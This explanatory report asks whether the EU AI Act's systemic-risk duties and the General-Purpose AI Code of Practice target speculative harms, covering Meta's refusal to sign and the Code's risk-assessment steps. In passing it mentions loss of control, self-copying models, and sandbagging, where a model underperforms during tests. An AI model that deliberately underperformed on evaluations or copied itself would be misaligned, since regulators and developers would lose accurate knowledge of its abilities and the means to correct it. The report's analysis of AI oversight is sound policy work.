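# Do the EU's systemic-risk duties for general-purpose AI regulate speculative harms?

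## What does the EU require of the most capable AI models?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers or helping to steer a surgical robot. One chapter covers the large models on which other companies build their products, and a few articles in that chapter apply only to the most capable of them. Developers of these most capable models must look for "systemic risks", roughly risks of harm on a very large scale, and must reduce the ones they find. Some of these risks have never caused a disaster, and the usual example is a model that helps someone to build a biological weapon.

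### Why the Act treats models apart from products

Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The typical example in the Act's recitals, the explanations that precede an EU law's articles and help courts interpret them, is a large generative model, which produces text, images, audio or video. The recitals also give a rough minimum size of a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A later measure is the amount of computation used in training, which regulators count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sets the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10²³ FLOP.

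The provider of a model is the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market. Selling access over the internet and offering the model as a download both count as placing it on the market.

Under the Act, a model becomes an "AI system" only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The distinction matters because the rules for systems depend on what people use them for. *AI Act*, an online overview of the law by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans a short list of practices, places heavy duties on high-risk uses, requires openness about some others (users must be told that a chatbot is a machine) and sets no rules for the rest.

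That scheme has no obvious place for a model that can do all of these things. The same model might be used in a CV-sorting tool, which is high-risk, and in a tool that tidies up spreadsheets, which is not. The company that makes the CV tool has its own duties, but it did not train the model and may know little about how it behaves. Recital 101 gives this as the reason for requiring documentation from the model's provider. A second reason to place duties on the provider relates more directly to systemic risk. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, the danger comes from the model itself and is present in every product that uses it with weak safeguards, whatever the product's stated purpose.

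The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still considering the draft. The Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 then added duties for what it called foundation models. That November, the French, German and Italian governments resisted binding rules for the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. The negotiators agreed on documentation duties for nearly every general-purpose model and heavier duties for the most capable ones, with a code of practice to supply the detail. According to European Sources Online, they reached the informal agreement on 9 December 2023, the Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024, and the Council, where national governments sit, did so on 21 May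 2024.

### The four duties of Article 55

The lower tier of duties is fairly light. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

The upper tier covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a class that the law presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the line for a general-purpose model. When CSET wrote in July 2025, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the models in it. Their providers must notify the Commission that they have such a model, and Article 55 then places four further duties on them:

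1. Evaluate the model. The provider has to test what the model can do, and part of the testing is adversarial, which means that testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks. The provider has to work out how the model could contribute to large-scale harm, whether through its development, its release or its use, and take steps to make that less likely or less severe.
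3. Track and report serious incidents. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities where the incident concerns them.
4. Secure the model. This means cybersecurity and also the physical protection of the machines that hold it. Someone who steals a copy of a model can run it without any of the filters and monitoring that the provider maintains on its own servers.

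Only the second of these is a general duty to reduce risk. The others mostly produce the information needed to do that, or stop the model from leaking out of the provider's control.

The Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the model presents systemic risk (recital 104). Under recital 97, a company that uses a general-purpose model without systemic risk only for its own internal processes can be exempt from the model rules, but models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that are still in research and development and not yet on the market.

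Article 55 is short and does not specify how much testing a provider must do or how much risk is acceptable. CSET found the Act "relatively vague" on how to carry out the duties. *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, made the same complaint and pointed out that the ambiguity hampers regulators as well as companies. The legislators had left these details to a code of practice.

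### The Code of Practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Independent experts wrote the code, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and a World Internet Conference news report (2025) puts their number at 13. Model providers took part in the process, alongside smaller companies, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil-society organisations, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data-protection authority, the IDPC.

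The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, by far the longest, is for providers subject to Article 55. Below, "the Code" means this chapter unless otherwise stated.

A provider that signs it, a signatory, agrees to follow a fixed cycle before releasing a model with systemic risk and again before a significant update. The signatory must first consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could come about, collects evidence, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It then compares the estimate with its acceptance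 criteria, which define how much risk is tolerable. The signatory chooses these criteria itself but must fix them in advance, so that it cannot loosen them when a launch date is near. If a risk does not meet the criteria, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the cycle. CSET, which judged the chapter to go "far beyond current industry practices", lists two resulting documents: a framework that sets out the company's general method, and a report on each model that justifies the decision to release it.

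Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the Commission's current list, 21 companies have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta has refused to sign. The safety chapter affects fewer companies than have signed it, because many signatories make models well below the threshold for systemic risk.

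A provider that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55, and Article 55(2) requires it to show by other adequate means that it does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code suggests that the provider could do this with a gap analysis, which compares its own measures with those in the Code. So even a company that rejects the Code will probably end up explaining how its measures differ from the Code's. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing.

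A company that signs the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office does not have to presume from the signature that the company has met its duties. In recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the legislators wrote that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". EU law attaches that presumption to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request. The recital contradicts an earlier statement by CSET that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will treat adherence as proof of compliance with the Act. The Center for AI Safety had told its readers much the same.

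Signing the Code is convenient in practice because the Commission has said it will concentrate on monitoring whether companies that adhere to the Code keep to it. The Commission also said that, at the start, it would not necessarily treat a signatory that had yet to implement everything as having broken its commitments. A signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years, and if the text changes, it will invite signatories to sign the new version.

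### When the duties apply, and what the 2026 Omnibus changed

The model rules came into effect in stages.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply to providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains the power to enforce them |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance |

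For the first year, providers of new models had legal duties that the AI Office could not yet enforce. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with powers that include fines. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said at the time that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale".

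The European Commission's service desk for the Act confirms the 2027 date for older models. That date applies to all four models on CSET's mid-2025 list, since they were on sale before August 2025. Some may well be out of use before their providers have to comply.

The Omnibus, which the Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026 to simplify the Act, could have changed these requirements. It took effect on 27 July, less than a week before enforcement was due to begin. It mainly delayed rules, moving those for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The legislators said they did this because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

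The legislators did not extend the delay to models. The four duties in Article 55 have not changed since 2024, and neither have the three dates above. The only amendment to the chapter on general-purpose models is procedural. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission can no longer approve a code by a formal implementing act, and must instead assess whether the code is adequate and publish its assessment. Outside that chapter, the European Union gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This gives the office a larger role in supervising products such as chatbots, but adds nothing to the duties in Article 55.

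Providers of very capable models now have to guard against catastrophic misuse, more than a year before makers of recruitment software have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This order is a little odd, because biased hiring tools are the more familiar problem.

### Precaution and the dispute over it

Under the precautionary principle, public authorities may take protective measures against a serious risk before scientists have resolved the uncertainty about it. The EU treaties make the principle a basis of environmental policy, and the EU's courts and legislators have extended it to public health and food safety.

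People disagree about whether Article 55 is a sound use of that principle. Industry critics and advocates of deregulation object that the duties target unproven catastrophes. In their view, companies must spend money and perhaps hold back products because of scenarios for which nobody has good evidence, under terms too vague for a developer to know when it has done enough. Many civil-society groups and safety researchers think the duties are too weak to count as precaution, because a company tests its own model and decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Some of them also worry that attention to catastrophe comes at the expense of people whom AI already harms, for instance through discrimination.

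## What did Meta and the other objectors claim?

The most prominent refusal to sign the Code came from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code. He objected to the Code, but not on the grounds that it regulates speculative harms.

### Kaplan's statement

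TheFly's *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* carries a six-sentence statement in which Kaplan wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said Meta would not sign because the Code creates legal uncertainties for model developers and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". He wrote that Meta shared their worry that the over-reach would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that want to build on them.

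He never called the harms speculative. He did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, or say whether Meta thinks these risks are real. He also did not name any measure or chapter of the Code, so it is hard to know which parts Meta thought went beyond the Act.

Both of his reasons concern how well the Code fits the law, and neither depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Even if everyone agreed that the next generation of models could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the Code could still be unclear about what developers must do, and could still demand things that the Act does not.

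Kaplan came closest to addressing the systemic-risk duties when he mentioned frontier models, the most capable models of the day. The Safety and Security chapter is the only one aimed specifically at their developers, so Meta may well have had it in mind. But the transparency and copyright chapters also cover frontier models, and his words fit a complaint about those chapters just as well.

Meta declined to sign any of the Code, although the Commission had already clarified that signatories could opt out of individual chapters (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025). Its complaint about uncertainty was also a little awkwardly timed, since the Commission published further guidance on the model rules the same day (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

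Meta had been more polite about the Act itself. In September 2024 it held off joining the AI Pact, under which companies promised to follow parts of the Act early. A spokesperson said Meta welcomed harmonised EU rules and was focusing on its compliance work (Reuters, *Meta will not immediately join EU's AI Pact ahead of new law*, 2024). Kaplan's complaint ten months later is compatible with that position, because he accused the Code of going beyond the Act, but his opening line suggests a wider unhappiness with European AI policy.

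### The company chiefs and the US government

The letter that Kaplan cited came from the heads of large European companies in early July 2025. He listed Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP among the signers. Three days after his post, LatestLY's *Meta Refuses To Sign EU's AI Code of Practice* quoted the same passage with "over 40" businesses and no names, so he may have edited the post. Other press accounts support part of his list. The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct* reports that Airbus and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, asked for a two-year delay to the Act. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice citing legal uncertainty* adds Mistral, the French model developer, and reports that the Commission declined the request.

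According to Kroet, the company chiefs wanted more time to comply, which is a complaint about preparation. If they had thought the risks were imaginary, they would presumably have asked for the duties to be removed, since two more years would not make a pointless rule useful. Most of these companies buy AI models or build products on them, and few train models large enough for Article 55 to apply. The Omnibus later delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which gave companies like these some of what they wanted, but it left the model rules on schedule.

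Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that when the Commission confirmed the Code as a compliance tool on 1 August 2025, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some basis, because refusing to sign puts companies at a disadvantage. A Commission spokesperson had responded to Meta's refusal by calling the Code a voluntary tool but "a solid benchmark", and had warned that companies using other means might face more scrutiny. Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could also expect smaller fines. But the accusation has no bearing on whether the risks in the Code are real.

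### The companies that signed

Meta was nearly alone among the large Western developers in not signing the Commission's AI code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic had also signed by then. The Commission's list has since become shorter, but all of these companies are still on it.

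The signatories' stated reasons were mostly practical. The Decoder reported that OpenAI saw the Code as a workable way to meet EU rules and to grow in the region. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought before the decision that the company would probably sign. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation* reports that he welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. Mistral signed despite having asked only weeks earlier for the Act to be delayed.

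Google also signed while keeping its reservations about EU regulation. It did the same with a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*, Google signed that code on 24 July 2026 and warned in the post announcing this that more regulatory complexity could work against Europe's goals of competitiveness and simpler rules.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose to sign only the Code's safety chapter. In its announcement, quoted in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it supports AI safety but called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It singled out the copyright provisions as over-reach.

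No company on the Commission's list signed the transparency and copyright chapters but left out the safety chapter. One would expect some to have done so if developers had disliked the catastrophic-risk duties most. xAI, the only partial signatory, signed only the safety chapter, which critics call speculative.

xAI's decision counts against the idea that industry objected mainly to the catastrophic risks, since at least one company that openly disliked the Code found the duties on those risks the easiest part to accept. But one company's choice is weak evidence. A developer that already had a safety policy could sign the chapter at fairly low extra cost, while changing how it collects training data might be far more expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code's measures with the companies' own risk policies, including documents from Anthropic,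 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated between April and September 2025. Reputation also matters, since few companies want headlines about refusing to sign a safety commitment.

### An explicit argument against speculative risk

The Center for Data Innovation made the objection directly in 2024, before the experts had drafted the Code. The center, part of an American think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, was responding to the AI Office's consultation on what the Code should contain. One of its six recommendations was that the office separate "actual risk from speculative risk" when it set duties for systemic risk.

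The passage is only three paragraphs long. Laid out step by step, the argument is roughly this:

1. Companies have limited money and staff for safety work. (The Center implies this without stating it.)
2. Some risks of general-purpose models are "known and observed", because people have already identified and documented them. Others are speculative and may arise in future.
3. Work on observed risks deals with tangible threats, so that is where safety effort should go.
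4. A code that concentrates on observed risks is a more practical safety tool than a "hypothetical framework" for forecasting. The people it affects will also trust it more, because they can see that it is grounded in reality.
5. Researchers can study possible future risks without the law placing duties on companies. The Center called this research essential.
6. Therefore the duties should focus primarily on known and observed risks, and the Code should state explicitly which risks are observed and which are speculative.

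The word "primarily" means the Center asked only for a difference in emphasis, so a code that followed its advice could still place some light duties on companies for risks nobody had observed. The Center also wanted the Code to develop in stages, starting from what companies could already do and growing as research and technology advanced. Between editions, a speculative risk could presumably become an observed one.

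The Center did not name any risk that it considered speculative, which makes the proposal hard to apply. Elsewhere in the submission, it recommended that the Code take its risk categories from international work, including that of the AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. This is hard to reconcile with its request to concentrate on observed risk, because the British institute, for example, spends much of its time testing for dangerous abilities that have not yet led to a disaster. The Center may have meant that such tests are a way of documenting a risk, but it did not say so.

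Some digital-rights and open-source groups have also accused the EU of attending to hypothetical catastrophes, though usually because they want more attention to present harms. Whether the law should wait for observed harm is a separate question that depends partly on what "speculative" means.

### Three meanings of "speculative"

People use the word for at least three different complaints about a risk:

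- **The harm has not yet happened.** A new dam that has never burst is an example. Engineers know how dams fail and can estimate the odds, so the risk is speculative only in the thin sense that nobody has drowned yet.
- **Nobody can estimate the probability.** A newly discovered animal virus might adapt to spread between people. Biologists understand how this happens, and it has happened with other viruses, but they may be unable to put a useful number on this one.
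- **Nothing shows that the mechanism works.** The claim that mobile-phone masts spread viruses belongs here. The trouble is that there is no good reason to think masts could do it at all.

None of the objectors draws this distinction, but this report uses it to sort their claims because evidence that answers one complaint may not address the others. Suppose a controlled trial showed that people with a chatbot's help could carry out a difficult step in making a pathogen, while people without it failed. That would be good evidence for part of the mechanism. But the trial would not measure how many people want to make a pathogen, so the probability of an attack would remain unclear, and the attack would still not have happened.

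| Objector | Main complaint | Sense of "speculative" |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, July 2025 | Legal uncertainty, measures beyond the Act, a brake on frontier models | None |
| European company chiefs | Too little time to comply | None |
| US administration | Pressure on American companies to sign | None |
| xAI | Copyright provisions and other requirements outside safety | None |
| Google, on the labelling code | Added regulatory complexity | None |
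| Center for Data Innovation | Duties for risks that nobody has observed | Not yet happened; possibly also mechanism unsupported |

In the Center's entry, "observed" most naturally means that the harm has occurred or begun to occur. But the Center also described the risks it wanted the duties to address as "identified and documented", and a laboratory can document a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it. A biological attack carried out with a model's help would count as speculative until one happened if only past harm counts, but it could count as observed much sooner if sound test results are enough. The Center made no argument about probability.

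### Meta's position in late 2026

Meta has still not signed the Code. In July 2026 it signed the labelling code, which has a similar name but nothing to do with systemic risk. Markus Reinisch, Meta's head of public policy for Europe, explained in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026) that this reflected the company's existing work on identifying AI-generated images, and he warned against overwhelming users with competing labels.

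Meta has its own written rules for catastrophic risk. It already had such a policy when Kaplan posted his statement; the Future of Life Institute dates the version then in force to 14 July 2025, four days earlier. A much fuller version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed on 8 April 2026, the date of Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, which correspond closely to three of the four risks that the Code names.

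To fall under the framework, a risk has to meet four criteria:

- It must be plausible, which means that Meta can identify a causal pathway to the outcome and define at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate.
- It must be catastrophic: large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- It must be "net new", so that nobody could bring about the outcome as described with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. This is a strict form of what researchers call marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do.
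- The damage must either be immediate or be impossible to repair once the outcome has occurred.

No criterion requires the harm to have already happened. Meta wrote that the outcomes on its list "need not reflect current capabilities of our models". A model can also reach the framework's highest risk level, "critical", by introducing new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot determine with current methods. Of the three complaints, only the lack of a credible mechanism keeps a risk off Meta's list.

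It would be a mistake to count Meta as a supporter of the speculative-harm objection, because it has already accepted that developers should assess catastrophes that have not occurred. A company can take a risk seriously and still not want a regulator to supervise how it does so, but that is an argument about who should decide. Under Meta's own framework, its chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk approves each release, and Meta can change the criteria when it likes.

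Meta has also applied these rules to its products. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that the remaining risks of Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026, were acceptable for use in its Meta AI assistant. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026), the successor model reached the "high" threshold before Meta added safeguards. Under the framework, that means its release could contribute substantially to a scenario that leads to a catastrophic outcome. Meta placed the model in the lowest band for loss of control, so the high rating must concern cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, or both. Meta then added safeguards, judged that they reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model. These are Meta's assessments of its own products, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

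In October 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder, its latest model, which it describes as a match for ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, wrote that Meta's duties under the Act depended on whether it published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Nine days later, Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary while opening the weights of a less advanced model.

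The Act's exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) noted in September in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. A model at Muse Wonder's level almost certainly belongs to that class, and if it does, Article 55 applies to it on the EU market whether or not its weights are public.

Meta does not appear to have explained publicly how it thinks it satisfies Article 55. OpenAI, by contrast, set out how its practices line up with the Code just before enforcement began, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. Meta's scaling framework would be the obvious starting point for the gap analysis that the Commission has suggested to non-signatories. That analysis would have to address harmful manipulation, which is one of the Code's four listed risks but not one of Meta's three. Meta leaves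 harms that are gradual or partly reparable to other internal processes.

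## Do the duties apply before any harm has been shown?

The duties apply before any harm has been shown. Article 55 binds a provider once its model belongs to the class of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and nobody has to show that this model, or any other, has hurt people. The Center for Data Innovation asked in 2024 for duties that dealt mainly with observed risks, but the legislators had already settled on wider wording, whose exact scope depends on a few phrases.

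### What counts as a systemic risk

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) quotes in an appendix, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model through the products other companies build on it to the people who use them.

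High-impact capabilities are abilities at or above the level of the most advanced models. That level keeps moving, so the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. The word "specific" should exclude dangers that much weaker models pose equally. If a small, old model can write a convincing scam email, then scam emails are unlikely to count as a systemic risk, even if many people lose money to them. On a strict reading, the definition can therefore include a harm that has never happened and leave out one that happens every day.

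The clause about the market is harder to interpret, but the more natural reading is that the impact would follow if the foreseeable effects occurred. A company's lawyer could argue that "having a significant impact" is in the present tense, so the impact must already exist even if the negative effects are only foreseeable. That reading is strained because it would make "reasonably foreseeable" almost redundant, except where the mere fear of a harm moves the market. The Code seems to adopt the more natural reading, since neither of its lists of the characteristics of a systemic risk includes a previous incident. The essential characteristics are specificity, market impact and spread, and those that may contribute include speed, irreversibility and the power of a few people to cause disproportionate damage.

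The Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable" on its own. The closest definition is in Article 3(13), which covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of AI systems. In the 2024 text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, this means a use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, so the definition repeats "reasonably foreseeable" without explaining it. It also fits general-purpose models badly, because they have no single intended purpose.

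If an effect is "reasonably foreseeable" in the ordinary sense, an informed person should be able to give reasons for expecting it, based on what people know about the model and the world, rather than just imagine it. The definition covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, so a provider cannot dismiss a risk just because the harm has not happened yet. The provider has a much stronger case for dismissing a risk if there is no evidence that the mechanism behind it works. The EU courts also have their own test for risks that are too hypothetical to regulate, which may narrow the phrase further.

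Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It sets no minimum probability, so a very severe harm can matter even if it is unlikely. For example, an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people has the same expected death toll, ten a year, as one with a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing 100. The Act does not require this calculation, and the numbers for it are not available for most AI risks. But because the definition includes probability, a provider still has to form some view of how likely a harm is, and cannot rely on its severity alone.

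Recital 110 gives examples of the risks the legislators had in mind. The copy published by DATUREX, a data-protection firm in Dresden, lists harmful bias, disinformation, and models that copy themselves or train other models, and ends with the risk of a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". When the Act passed, biased software had already harmed people, but no self-copying model had damaged a city. Recitals do not create duties, but this one makes it very hard to argue that the legislators meant only observed harms.

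Article 55(1)(b), as RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces it, requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources. The word "possible" looks redundant, because a risk is already a possible harm. It is probably there because a provider starts with a set of candidate risks and does not yet know which of them meet the definition. Requiring a company to assess candidates makes sense, but requiring it to mitigate them is more awkward, because a literal reader might conclude that the company must guard against anything that could turn out to be a systemic risk. The definition limits this, since even a candidate must be a candidate for something with actual or reasonably foreseeable effects.

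### The presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP

A general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities. These are hard to measure directly, so Article 51 uses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as a stand-in.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient historical example because Meta disclosed the figures. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a standard approximation, training takes six operations per parameter per token: about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. So:

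6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The training compute for Meta's model was nearly four times the threshold. The Act's rules for models did not yet apply, but under them Meta would have crossed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training. Meta released a version with 70 billion parameters on the same day. Its training compute, at about 15 trillion tokens, works out to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

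The presumption depends on the size of the training run, not on what the model can do with a virus or a computer network. The result would be the same if Meta's testers had found the model harmless. Some countries similarly require inspections of every reservoir above a certain volume, whether or not anybody suspects a leak.

The amount of computation used in training is a rough guide to a model's capability, because a company with better methods can train a more capable model with less computation than a badly run project uses. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when technical progress, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, makes this necessary. The advantage of counting operations is that a company can do it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

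### Who has to prove what

The procedure is in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the version of the text in force since July 2026.

| Step | Who makes the case | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Provider | The model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, usually because it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Rebuttal | Provider | Exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics |
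| Designation | Commission | The model presents systemic risk under the criteria in Annex XIII |
| Reassessment of a designation | Provider | Objective, detailed and new reasons, at the earliest six months after the decision |
| Compliance with Article 55 | Provider | It has met the duties, by following the Code or by other adequate means |

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for notification or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The two weeks can therefore start before the model exists. A company that has booked the computers for a very large training run may already know that its model will meet the condition. The model cannot have harmed the public at that stage, because it is not finished.

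To rebut the presumption, the provider must send "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with the notification. Arguing that no general-purpose model has yet caused a catastrophe would not help, because that may be true of every model in the class and Article 52 concerns the characteristics of the particular model. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's account of the Commission's guidance of 18 July 2025, reports that a provider can contest the presumption by pointing to the model's capabilities. A provider whose badly run project produced a mediocre model might therefore succeed. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, including because the evidence is inconclusive, it rejects them and the model stays in the class.

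The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It then carries more of the burden of justifying the classification. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, measured abilities and number of users, none of which measures harm the model has already caused.

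A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment every six months. Article 52 has no equivalent for a model that was classified through the presumption. This seems a little unfair to providers of older models, because a model that was among the best when its developer notified the Commission may be well behind two years later.

After classification, the provider still bears the burden. The Code sets out what its signatories are to do. If a provider has not signed it, the Commission assesses the provider's alternative measures under Article 55(2), which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces.

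### From a list of risks to a decision on release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is about to release a model that is very good at writing and repairing software. It starts by identifying risks (Commitment 2). It lists the risks the model could pose within five broad types, which match the effects listed in Article 3(65), using research, past incidents and near misses, and information from the AI Office. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, concentration of power and risks to animal welfare. The company then decides which of the risks it has listed are systemic.

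The company has no such choice about the four specified systemic risks, which the drafters chose partly by looking at international practice. It must identify cyber offence as a systemic risk even if it thinks the danger is unproven. Under recital (i) of the Code, where the list of specified risks leaves room for doubt, signatories are to interpret it in good faith in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. That gives a sceptical company one small opening, but in most cases it will have to make its argument later, when it estimates the size of the risk.

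Next, the company writes scenarios. In one, a criminal group with modest skills uses the model to find a flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals run, and locks the hospitals out of their patient records. The company then traces how this could happen. The criminals would need access to the model, a way around its refusals, a flaw that nobody has repaired, a working attack and some means of spreading it. Listing these requirements makes the scenario easier to test, because investigators can examine each one. A scenario with no credible path to harm would be hard to take any further.

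The analysis (Commitment 3) combines general information, such as forecasts and the abilities of rival models, with tests of the model. The Code's examples include benchmarks, adversarial testing and uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model's help. In this case, testers might give the model old hospital software with known flaws and see how many it can exploit. They have to give it tools at least as good as the criminals would have, and use a version with few safeguards where appropriate. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its ability during a test. For most risks, the European Commission's text treats at least 20 working days as an appropriate period for evaluation, and independent outside testers normally have to take part.

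The company then estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. It may give percentages and sums in euros, but it may also use words. One of the Code's examples is "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". A company therefore cannot drop a risk on the grounds that nobody can calculate it. But "unlikely" might mean one in twenty to one company and one in a million to another, and the label can hide the fact that nobody knows the probability. The Code asks for state-of-the-art estimation methods, which helps little where the best available methods are poor.

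The company then compares each risk with its acceptance criteria (Commitment 4). For each of the four specified risks, it has to define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. A tier for cyber offence might be that the model can break into well-defended software without an expert's help. The company chooses the tiers, and none has to refer to past attacks.

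It must also add a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests missed part of its ability, or someone gets around the safeguards. Our software company might decide to treat the tier as reached once the model succeeds in a third of its attempts, since a determined criminal can try many times. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate but does not set its size.

If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it may have to restrict the model, keep it off the market or withdraw it, as well as adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. The rule covers further development as well as release. So a company could have to hold back a model because of what it expects the model to be able to do in a few months.

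### The precautionary principle in recital (g)

Recital (g) of the Code states the principle behind this. Signatories recognise the "important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". They therefore recognise that they should consider current trends in how models are developed and adopted when they identify systemic risks.

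Extrapolating a trend means asking where it leads if it continues. If three successive models could exploit 5, 15 and 40 percent of the flaws in a test, the company should consider what happens when the next one can exploit most of them. Expected adoption also matters. A model that gives bad advice to a few hundred hospital technicians causes a small, local problem, but the same fault could cause far more trouble if most European hospitals are likely to use the model within two years.

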